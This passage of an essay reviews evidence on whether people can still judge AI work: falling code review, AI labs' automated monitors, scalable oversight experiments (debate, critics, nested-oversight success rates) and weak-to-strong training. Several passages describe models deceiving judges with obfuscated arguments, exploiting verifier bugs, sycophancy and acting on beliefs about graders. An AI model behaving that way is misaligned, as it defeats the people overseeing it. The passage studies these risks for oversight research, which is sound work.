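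About three-quarters of the participants said that the extension had not affected their experience on X. People can therefore change how they feel about their opponents without noticing a change in what they read. But the effect was small, and a week is too short to show whether it would grow or fade. Hostile posts also attracted no more engagement than other political posts, which makes it less certain that a ranking optimised for engagement would favour them. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) offers some evidence that it might, from a controlled experiment in which rewarding engagement and personalising the ranking together made audiences more polarised.

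*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) may explain why the experiments of 2020 found nothing. In summer 2023, the researchers paid 4,965 X users to spend about seven weeks on either the ranked feed or the chronological one. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved users' opinions in a conservative direction. Users who made this switch were, for instance, 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one changed none of the political attitudes measured.

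The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and people who left that feed generally kept following the same accounts. An experiment that only switches a ranking off could therefore miss an effect that took place years earlier. Only about a quarter of the users had chosen the chronological feed, so they may have differed from the others from the start and may respond differently to what they see. A change of opinion is also not by itself a loss of judgement. But if the continued follows explain the result, much of a faulty ranking's effect can remain after a company removes it. This is still far from lock-in, because people can unfollow an account.

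Ranking a feed better might do more good than not ranking it at all. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five new rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people for up to six months around the 2024 US election. One moved posts that showed compassion or careful reasoning up the feed and moved insults and outrage down. Another added news from 95 credible outlets. On average, the new rankings narrowed the gap between how people felt about their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees.

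That result is modest, and so is its statistical support. Stray and colleagues planned to examine ten outcomes. If the rankings had no effect and the outcomes were independent, at least one would still pass the usual test of significance about 40 per cent of the time. The similar finding from Piccardi and colleagues makes chance a less likely explanation. The rankings had no detectable effect on well-being or news knowledge.

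The new feeds also had little effect on how long people spent on the platforms. People spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. If the effect were as small across a whole platform, competition would give companies little reason to refuse such a change. But users reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with the ranking that added news and one that challenged political stereotypes. A company that judged the new feeds by asking users whether they liked them might reject a change that made people less hostile to each other.

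All these experiments changed what a few thousand people read, but politicians and publishers kept writing for the ordinary feed. Facebook's documents suggest that much of the harm after 2018 came from writers adapting to the new MSI score, an effect that a browser extension cannot reproduce. Stray and colleagues expect writers to adapt to their rankings too, by writing more constructive posts if a platform rewards them. But their rankings use language models to score posts for compassion or fairness, and a party that learned to write 80 per cent negative posts for MSI could also learn to write attacks that such a model scores as compassionate. A platform could test this by adopting one of these rankings for a whole country and having people read what that country's politicians post a year later.

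## Records from software, AI research, medicine and mathematics

Most people can't tell whether a program, a proof or the reading of a medical scan is sound, although anyone can complain about a chatbot or a social media feed. Societies rely on experts to judge such work, and experts now hand much of their work to AI. If step 4 is right, records from their workplaces should show people approving more and more work that they don't understand.

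Verification means establishing that a result is correct. Comprehension means being able to explain what a piece of work does, why, and how it could fail. Experts have usually gained both by doing or reading the work themselves, so there was little need to distinguish them. AI makes the distinction necessary, because people can verify some of its results without comprehending them and approve others without doing either.

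### More code for each reviewer

In most software projects, programmers have a colleague review each code change, and the colleague can comment on particular lines. For *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) collected public records of these reviews from 224 organisations with open-source AI projects. They compared the first three months of 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with October 2025 to June 2026.

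They recognised AI-assisted changes by traces that some tools leave, such as a signature in the project's history. By spring 2026 these made up about 17 per cent of all changes. Many tools leave no trace, so the real share is higher, and the middle column below probably includes some AI-written code.

| | Early 2024, no AI detected | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
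| Changes reviewed by another person | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Comment rate compared with early 2024 | 100% | 46% | 36% |
| Lines per reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

The last two rows are derived from the monthly totals that Bodkin and colleagues published. Comments per thousand lines fell mostly because each change contained far more code, though reviewers also wrote about a quarter fewer comments on each change. The fall was similar in projects that were active throughout, so new projects with laxer habits don't explain all of it. A manager who tracked only the share of ordinary changes that somebody had reviewed would have seen nothing wrong.

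Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm people long before AI writes anything an expert couldn't understand. The loss would be relative, because each change might be readable but nobody would have time to read them all properly.

Human review fell most for 42 accounts that submitted changes in bulk. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and a fifth in June 2026, while the accounts' share of all accepted changes rose from 5 to 15 per cent. Newer projects explain much of the fall in review, since people still reviewed 44 per cent of these accounts' changes in June in projects active throughout the period. The researchers selected the accounts by volume and did not establish how many used AI. People also reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than others, but the gap disappears when projects with more regular contributors are given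 more weight, so a few busy projects may be responsible.

Comments are only a proxy for comprehension. A reviewer can understand a change fully and write nothing because it is fine. If AI tools now catch small slips before a person looks, the person has less to mention. Colleagues may also discuss a change in a meeting that leaves no public record. The line counts include automatically generated files, which people rarely read closely, so more of those files would lower the comment rate without any loss of attention. Comments can also overstate comprehension, since a reviewer can leave ten remarks about layout without knowing what the code does. They also don't measure how well the person who submitted the change understands it.

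Even so, the fall in comments deserves a closer look. Bodkin and colleagues cite earlier research in which reviewers said their main difficulty was understanding the change, and in which wider participation in review predicted better software after release. They propose a more direct measure of understanding, comprehension audits, in which people explain their work to an examiner.

Companies could also check whether lightly reviewed code fails more often. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for whether oversight keeps up with automated research. One proposal is to look back at known faults and record how long each took to find and how much human and automated review the code had received. If faults in lightly reviewed code were no more common and took no longer to find, the fall in comments would matter much less.

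### Inside the AI companies

The companies that build AI use it more heavily than almost anyone else. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company adopted as of May 2026, and a typical engineer was contributing eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic expects that its engineers will eventually stop writing code and only review it. If they then can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, human review will limit the pace of AI development. The company reports that review has already become a bottleneck.

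A bottleneck is a sign that people are still checking, but it also gives a company a reason to check less. Anthropic now has an automated reviewer, itself a version of Claude, read every proposed change. In a test on past changes, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website. The ordinary checks had missed all of those bugs, so automated review is a useful addition to them. The test can't show that automated review could replace people, because it left out every bug that people had caught.

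Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development. The figure is for August 2026 and had been below 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Leading means that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all three without understanding the work.

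About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. One automated monitor screens every action before an agent takes it, and another examines the records afterwards. Mint reports that the second monitor flags roughly 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases reach a person. That may be enough if the software picks the right 50, but these counts can't show how many serious cases it misses.

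Some researchers say they have largely stopped reading code. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI wrote in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026), "I myself barely look at raw code anymore," and said that colleagues were losing the ability and the will to take real ownership of work done by models. Another OpenAI researcher, posting on X as roon, wrote that staff had little choice but to ask a second copy of the company's Astra model to read what the first had produced. Roon thought people had still been reading the code as recently as one or one and a half model generations earlier. Bodkin and colleagues quote both researchers. An employee quoted in Anthropic's piece described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

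These statements come from a few individuals, and Selsam was writing specifically about the risks of AI. But no leading AI company has published a measure of how well its staff understand what their agents produce, so such statements are among the most direct evidence available.

OpenAI's figures suggest that its researchers still have to be attentive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimated that agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that part of the rise may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reported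 that work that looks finished can also contain mistakes that take a lot of human effort to correct.

As long as agents fail about half the time, researchers have good reason to keep examining the output. If Bainbridge was right, researchers will get worse at this as failures become rarer, and Shen and Tamkin's experiment suggests that new staff may never learn to do it well.

The success rates varied widely between kinds of work:

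| Task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

Agents did better here at communication and analysis than at writing code, although Step 1 might lead us to expect them to do best at code, since a computer can test whether it works. Communication and analysis may be easier tasks. But a mistake in a summary is also easier to overlook than a server crash, so some of the gap could come from failures that nobody noticed. We can't use the percentages to distinguish these explanations.

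Choosing what to work on still depends mostly on people. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, used to write all his code by hand and now leaves whole experiments to AI, but would not let it design a complex system by itself. Infobae reports that researchers who worked on the early training of GPT-6 Astra credited people with all its central ideas. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

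Anthropic tested this kind of judgement by finding 129 moments when a researcher had taken a research session in an unhelpful direction, and asking models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the models' suggestions with what the researcher had done. It preferred the suggestion of Anthropic's best model 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. So models could already offer useful second opinions, but a researcher who always followed them would often have given up a better idea. These results depend on an AI's judgement of which idea was better.

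A workplace can lose understanding that no single employee had. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, from September 2026, reported that researchers were using an internal channel for asking each other for help less than before, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. One team had reportedly closed its staffed support sessions because agents were answering the questions. People get faster answers this way, but they lose a chance to learn what their colleagues are building.

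People outside the companies see much less. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing, but the public has to take much of the reasoning on trust.

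### Colonoscopies after AI arrived

Programmers who stop reading code may still be able to read it. To find out whether experts have lost an ability, researchers have to watch them work without AI. A trial in Poland let researchers do this with doctors.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen as the camera moves. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The centres were in a trial, so they still did many colonoscopies without AI. The study compared these unaided procedures from the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after.

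| Procedures | Number | Patients with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived, unaided | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, unaided | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall persisted after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the fall was not due to beginners failing to learn. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who got used to the AI's prompts became less focused when working without them.

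This is some of the best evidence so far for absolute loss in real work, but the design leaves room for other explanations. The study had no comparison group of similar clinics without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have lowered the rate. The centres recorded 795 procedures in the first period and 1,382 in the second, and busier doctors may look less carefully. The patients in the two periods may also have differed in ways that age and sex don't capture.

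The results with AI add to this doubt. Randomised trials have generally found that such systems help doctors find more adenomas. Yet doctors who used AI in the second period found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had found unaided in the first. Their own attention may have declined by more than the AI could make up for. Or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the heavier workload may have affected every procedure.

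Three months is also a short time in which to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. Doctors could form a habit of waiting for the machine's prompt that quickly, and might drop it just as quickly. Researchers could test this by showing doctors the same recorded procedures before they start using AI, some months later, and again after a period without it.

A clinic could easily miss this kind of decline. If these centres had used AI for every patient, they would have had no later unaided results to compare with the earlier ones.

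### Seventeen million lines

In mathematics, people can sometimes be confident that a result is right without understanding it. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was unproved until 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Alpöge guided the approach but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

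The proof certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Reading it at one line every five seconds, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would take almost 12 years. Yet the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day, after several independent checks.

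A proof in Lean is built from small logical steps. Lean's core, called the kernel, accepts a step only if a fixed set of rules allows it. The kernel is short enough for specialists to study closely, and programmers have written separate checkers that repeat its work. It rejects any result that depends on an invalid step, no matter who wrote the proof, how long it is or how convincing it sounds.

This makes the kernel very different from the evaluators in step 3. Wen and colleagues' raters had only a few minutes for each output and accepted many wrong ones, whereas the kernel checks every step of a proof and almost never accepts an invalid one. A system that searches harder for something the kernel will accept therefore finds more real proofs rather than more persuasive mistakes. The main exception is a bug in the kernel, which a system under enough optimisation pressure might find and exploit.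 Running several independent checkers greatly reduces that risk.

People still have to make sure that the formal statement matches what they meant, because the kernel checks only that it follows from the axioms, the system's basic assumptions. Lean can list the axioms a proof uses, so an extra one is easy to spot, but a misleading statement can be harder to notice. For example, Lean's ordinary subtraction for natural numbers has no negative results, so 3 − 5 = 0. Someone who forgets this can write a formula that looks right but means something else. Contradictory conditions are worse, because they make every claim that depends on them true. Lean would accept a proof of any claim about "every odd number divisible by two", since no such numbers exist.

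For the Riemann hypothesis, this check is manageable. The hypothesis says that every number at which the zeta function equals zero, apart from the well-understood cases of −2, −4, −6 and so on, is a complex number whose real part is exactly one half. Lean's mathematical library expresses this in a few lines. A specialist can compare those lines, and the definitions they rely on, with a textbook. Mathematicians had already used many of those definitions to prove other theorems, which gave them opportunities to notice mistakes. Because they understand the few lines that say what has been proved, they can trust the 17 million lines of proof that nobody has read.

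That doesn't tell mathematicians why the hypothesis is true, which they usually want to know because the ideas in one proof often help with other problems. A version of only 76,000 lines followed on 25 November, and Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with further computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). At the same pace, someone could read this version in about 13 working days, though understanding it would take longer.

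Mathematicians can also wait, because a proof does not change while they study it and has no effect on the world in the meantime. A company that runs millions of lines of AI-written code cannot wait in the same way. The code is already handling payments or training the next model, and agents may rewrite parts of it before anyone has understood the current version.

### Questions that can be stated exactly

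Few questions outside mathematics can be stated this exactly, but some in computing can. Programmers have proved, for instance, that certain compilers and the core of one operating system behave as their specifications require. Even then, the specification can be difficult to write. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that no item in the result be smaller than the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. The specification must also require the result to contain exactly the items in the original list.

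A system under pressure to produce programs that pass formal verification can sacrifice anything the specification leaves out, and the proof will still be valid. The same can happen to the omitted goods in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Ordinary software usually relies on tests, which cover even less. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the supplied checks missed a program that ignored refunds. A formal proof would also have missed it if nobody had specified that refunds reduce what a customer owes.

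In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call software engineering something of an exception because computers can check much of the output and mistakes show up quickly. This also makes it easier to train AI to write software. They say agents struggle more with law, where checking an answer takes a qualified practitioner, and with long-range planning, where nobody has a correct plan to compare against. This supports step 1, since AI seems to improve fastest where checking is easiest.

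Medicine falls in between. A pathologist can examine a growth and say whether it is an adenoma, and a second colonoscopy can find some adenomas that the first missed. It takes many years to establish whether a screening programme helps people live longer. Whether the programme is worth the anxiety and the cost is partly a question of values, so no checker can settle it.

Christiano's examples are harder still, because nobody knows how to write a formal definition of a safe city or a good life. A computer could prove that a policing plan leads to the fewest reported crimes in a model of the city. Even if the proof were flawless, reported crime would still be a proxy for safety, and the model might leave out officers who discourage people from reporting. The proof might also make the plan harder to challenge, if people assumed its certainty applied to the real city.

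People could still let machines verify whatever someone can state exactly and focus on the rest themselves. A computer can check that a budget adds up, which leaves people more time to argue about whether it is fair. This works only if they spend the saved time on the harder questions. The code review records don't show whether programmers are doing so. Reviewers now write fewer comments on each change, but nobody has compared what the comments are about.

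## Experiments on helping people judge what they cannot check

When nobody can state a question exactly enough for a machine to check the answer, a person has to judge it. The main technical response to step 4 is to have AI help that person. Researchers call this scalable oversight, meaning methods that help people supervise systems whose work they could not check unaided. Christiano helped propose debate, one of the best-known methods, the year before he published *What failure looks like*.

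These methods rely on answers being easier to check than to produce. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that 83 and 97 do. Proving an answer wrong can be easier still. Many of the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment overlooked faults like a balance that ignored refunds. Thinking of a test for that fault takes skill, but if an assistant had suggested entering a charge and an equal refund, the programmers could have seen the fault in seconds, with very little skill.

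AI models are also better at checking answers than at producing them. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), models that could solve 60 to 74 per cent of a set of hard coding and logic problems could tell right answers from wrong ones 76 to 91 per cent of the time. Part of that difference exists because a yes-or-no guess is often right. The advantage may disappear for goals like a safe city, where the only real check is to wait and see what happens.

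### Arguing in front of a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei described debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In its basic form it works like this:

1. Two capable models receive a question and defend different answers.
2. They take turns to argue and to point out faults in each other's arguments.
3. A judge who knows less than either model reads the exchange and picks a winner. The judge can be a person or a weaker model.
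4. If developers are using the debate for training, they reward the winner.

The hope is that exposing a lie is easier than defending one. Suppose a model supports its answer with a calculation of a million steps, one of which is wrong. The judge can't read them all, but the opponent can ask for the result at the halfway point and say which half contains the mistake, then repeat this within that half. After about 20 rounds only one step is left, and the judge can check it.

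Debate fails if the opponent can't find the mistake either. A dishonest model might build a long argument with a flaw that nobody can find, even if its opponent is fairly sure that the conclusion is false. Theorists call this the problem of obfuscated arguments and have designed variants of debate to reduce it.

Early experiments gave mixed results. In *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues asked judges questions about a story that only the debaters could read. AI judges were right 76 per cent of the time with debate and 48 per cent without it. For human judges, the figures were 88 and 60 per cent. But the debaters could quote from the story, so the judges may have benefited mainly from seeing the relevant passages. Elasky and colleagues note that debate has less of an advantage when the judge can read the text too.

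In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) also compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer unopposed, on mathematics, coding and logic problems where nothing was hidden from the judge. Debate still did better than consultancy, but by a smaller margin than when information was hidden, and it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

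The judges in the two experiments faced different difficulties. Khan and colleagues' judges had seen too little of the evidence, like the rater in Lang and colleagues' model who reads only a log file. Kenton and colleagues' judges often had the whole problem in front of them but weren't good enough at solving it. The relative loss in step 4 could involve either difficulty, but more evidence alone would not help people who can't follow what they already have.

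### One good objection

In a simpler method, one model does the work, a second model (the critic) lists possible flaws in it, and a person checks each flaw before deciding whether to accept the work. OpenAI researchers tried this on summaries in 2022 and on computer code in 2024. In both cases, the critics helped people find flaws. The code critic also reported bugs that did not exist, though people working with it reported fewer of these than the critic did alone. In the 2022 experiment, larger models were better critics, but their own work was harder to criticise, so it isn't obvious which effect would grow faster as models get larger.

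False alarms could also become a bigger problem as AI gets better. Suppose a critic flags 80 per cent of faulty programs and 10 per cent of sound ones. If 100 programs in 1,000 are faulty, it flags 80 faulty programs and 90 sound ones, so nearly half its warnings are real. If better models cut the faulty programs to ten, the same critic flags eight faulty programs and 99 sound ones. About 12 in 13 warnings are then false, and a reviewer may stop reading them.

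Elasky and colleagues combined the two methods. One model proposed a solution, and a critic decided whether to agree with it. Both then argued their case to a weaker model, which judged whether the solution was right. The researchers gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers when scoring the judge, so it couldn't do well by approving everything. They also checked samples of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem itself.

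| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy | Judge checked for itself, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 7.3 to 14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

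The gains in the first three rows were statistically significant, and the differences in the last two were not. The first row has a range because the gain depended on how the researchers worded the judge's instructions.

Where debate helped, the judge's false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge wrongly rejected hardly any more right answers. In Wen and colleagues' experiment with human judges, training raised the false positive rate by 18 to 24 points. The judges and tasks were too different to subtract one figure from the other, but a critic of this quality might not undo all of the damage done by training on a bad score.

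Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. Neither condition held in the last two rows. The gpt-oss judge did much less checking of its own once there was a critic, and tended to summarise the critic's opinion. Shaw and Nave's participants behaved similarly with their chatbot. So a critic meant to help an evaluator check answers may lead the evaluator to check less.

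Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first objection. In the three successful pairings, removing the later rounds left 94 to 99 per cent of the verdicts unchanged. Adding a second model to argue for the solution didn't produce the same benefit in the coding tests, so the judge needed an independent check rather than more argument. A company could get most of the gain by asking for only one critique of each answer.

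But there were only five pairings, all the judges were AI models, and every problem had a known answer. The researchers also didn't train any models on the verdicts. A critic rewarded for convincing the judge might learn to make objections that only sound good, and then step 3 would apply to the critic too.

### A stronger opponent

If AI keeps improving, a method that works today may not work on the next model. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) modelled how the chance of successful oversight depends on the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees.

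They treated oversight as a game and gave each side an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players. If the overseer has rating *G* and the other system has rating *H*,

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

Equal ratings give each side a 50 per cent chance. An overseer rated 400 points lower wins about 9 per cent of the time.

These ratings are for one game, and general ability may matter more in some games than in others. In the model, a system's rating in a game stays flat while it is too weak to play, then rises in a straight line with its general ability, and levels off once it has mastered the game. For example, if both sides' ratings rise half as fast as their general ability, a general gap of 400 points becomes a gap of 200 in the game. An overseer with that disadvantage, but otherwise evenly matched, wins 24 per cent of the time.

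Engels and colleagues also studied nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model and checks the next. Smaller steps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. Suppose the overseer has an advantage of 300 points when both sides are equally capable, and general ability carries over fully to the game. The chance of covering a general gap of 400 points would then be:

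| Number of steps | Chance that each check succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 64% | 41% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |

Two steps are best here. Without the head start, splitting the gap into two steps would make things worse, giving about 6 per cent instead of the 9 per cent from one step.

They then measured how real models performed in four games and estimated the chance that nested oversight would succeed across a general gap of 400 points:

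| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, in which players try to identify a hidden enemy | 13.5% |
| Finding a deliberate weakness in code | 10.0% |
| A simulated war game | 9.4% |

The rates were lower still for stronger systems. Even the highest rate would be far too low if one failure could be permanent, as assumed in step 5.

These estimates depend on the rules of each game, and a real overseer might have more time, better tools or several chances to catch the same system. The gap in ability between overseer and system matters more than the absolute level. In Mafia, Engels and colleagues found that detection improved faster than deception as general ability rose, so overseers would gain if both sides improved equally. They tested only one version of the game, with five villagers and one enemy.

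People's own ability won't rise as fast as AI's, so in this model the overseer can keep up only if most of its ability comes from AI. People would then depend on the first trusted model and on every check after it, much as the people in Christiano's factory story depend on AI auditors.

### Learning from a worse teacher

Developers could also accept that people will make mistakes and hope that models don't learn them. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea, called weak-to-strong generalisation, in 2023. They trained a strong model on a weaker model's labels, some of which were wrong, and tested it against the right answers. The strong model usually did better than the weak one. For example, if the weak model is right 60 per cent of the time and the strong model would reach 90 per cent with perfect labels, reaching 75 per cent would recover half of the difference.

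This can happen because the student already has some idea of what a right answer is. If the teacher's mistakes are random, the right answers form a simpler pattern to learn than the teacher's labels. But a student can also learn mistakes that follow a pattern. If a teacher always prefers agreement, for example, the student can easily learn to agree. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* that students in these experiments avoid some but not all of their teachers' errors.

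Christiano and others described the underlying problem in 2021. An AI might report what it knows, or it might report what a person with limited evidence would conclude. Both earn the same score when people judge correctly, so training can't separate them. But reporting what a person would conclude earns more when people are wrong in a predictable way. Christiano and Ngo disagreed on the same question, whether AI would learn to follow instructions or to please the person giving them.

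Harris and colleagues try to deal with judges' predictable errors by telling the model about them. Each training example comes with a description of the judge who scored it, including the judge's bias or weakness. The model learns to behave differently for different judges. After training, developers describe a better judge than any they had, and hope the model will behave as that judge would want.

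In one experiment, a model had to say whether a user's addition was correct. Before some adjustments, it earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong sum and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for accepting one, depending on how suggestible the judge was. The model was told how many points it would earn for accepting. When the researchers then described a judge who gave nothing for false agreement, the model accepted 22 per cent of wrong sums, compared with 48 per cent for a model trained without such descriptions. The 22 per cent is an average of nine runs, of which six worked well and three remained sycophantic.

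In the other experiment, they trained a model on politically slanted text, labelled by slant, and then asked it for unbiased answers. An AI grader rated 65 per cent of the answers even-handed, compared with 50 per cent when the training text had no labels. The original model scored 82 per cent before this training, so the labels limited the damage from the slanted text, but by this measure the model was still less even-handed than before. The grader was closely related to the model that wrote the training text, so it may have favoured that model's style.

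Neither experiment tested the hardest case, Christiano's scenario, in which all the available judges might make the same mistake without anyone knowing. In one experiment, some of the judges in training were less suggestible, and with them the model already scored best by rejecting wrong sums. In the other, the slanted texts came from both left and right, so an unbiased answer lay somewhere between them. In Christiano's scenario, developers could still ask the model to imagine a perfect judge, but training would have given it no examples of how that judge differed from the available ones.

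The method also teaches a model to act on its beliefs about its grader, a tendency Højmark and colleagues measured in o3. A model trained on descriptions of judges might behave well only while it believes those descriptions.

### Ninety-two pairs of proposals

All these methods need an AI that can recognise good work, which is hard to test when nobody knows the right answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this ability by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Nobody had carried out the proposals, so the paper compared the models' choices with those of experienced researchers.

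An AI model wrote the proposals. Ten researchers, with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimated that other researchers would make the same choice 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60 per cent of the time. Guessing on 92 pairs would be expected to give between about 40 and 60 per cent, so even the best result is close to the edge of that range, and every other model fell within it. Some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs, which makes the result even less certain.

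The researchers often disagreed too. Before the discussions, they agreed on only 53 per cent of pairs written for the same question, about what chance would give. Discussion raised agreement to 68 per cent where the first researcher was strongly confident, but didn't raise it overall. Some disagreed because someone had misread a proposal, and others because they had different expectations about future AI or weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. So people with similar jobs couldn't reliably agree on which safety research was worth doing, and developers who trained a reward model on the researchers' first impressions would be training it mostly on noise.

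The models also had specific faults that developers might be able to fix. Changing the order of two proposals sometimes changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had inspired it, despite instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs they tested.

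Newer models do not seem to be improving. In *AI #195*, Mowshowitz wrote in November 2026 that once a shortcut is removed, scores decline over time and end up below chance, especially for OpenAI's models. He suggested that the models may have a different philosophy of research from the people who set the answers. A score well below chance would fit that explanation, because a model with no opinion should be right about half the time. But it would also fit a model that had learned to prefer impressive but poor proposals, and agreement scores can't distinguish between the two explanations.

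*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), another benchmark for research judgement, had a very different result. It gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. The models chose experiments, a separate AI wrote the code, and the experiments' results determined the score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the score of the best expert attempts with less than half as much computing, though the uncertainty was large. The two benchmarks differ in more than scoring, since *TasteVal* gives the model a problem, while *TASTE* is partly about which problems are worth choosing. But choosing a problem is also the part of research that is hardest to score quickly.

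### Forecasts that come due

Forecasting is another kind of judgement that AI can now practise against a clear score. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero would be a tie:

| Period | Bots' relative score |
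|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer difference was so small that, if the teams were equally good, chance would produce one at least as large about 94 per cent of the time. The best individual professionals still outperformed the best bots, taking the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

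Other results were similar. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that in September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines.

This evidence is useful because forecasting is part of judging where events are heading. An official could ask a good forecasting bot whether a new law would reduce reported crime. But a forecasting question needs a definite answer that somebody will later record, so the forecast would still be about reported crime and not about crime itself.

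### Explaining the difference

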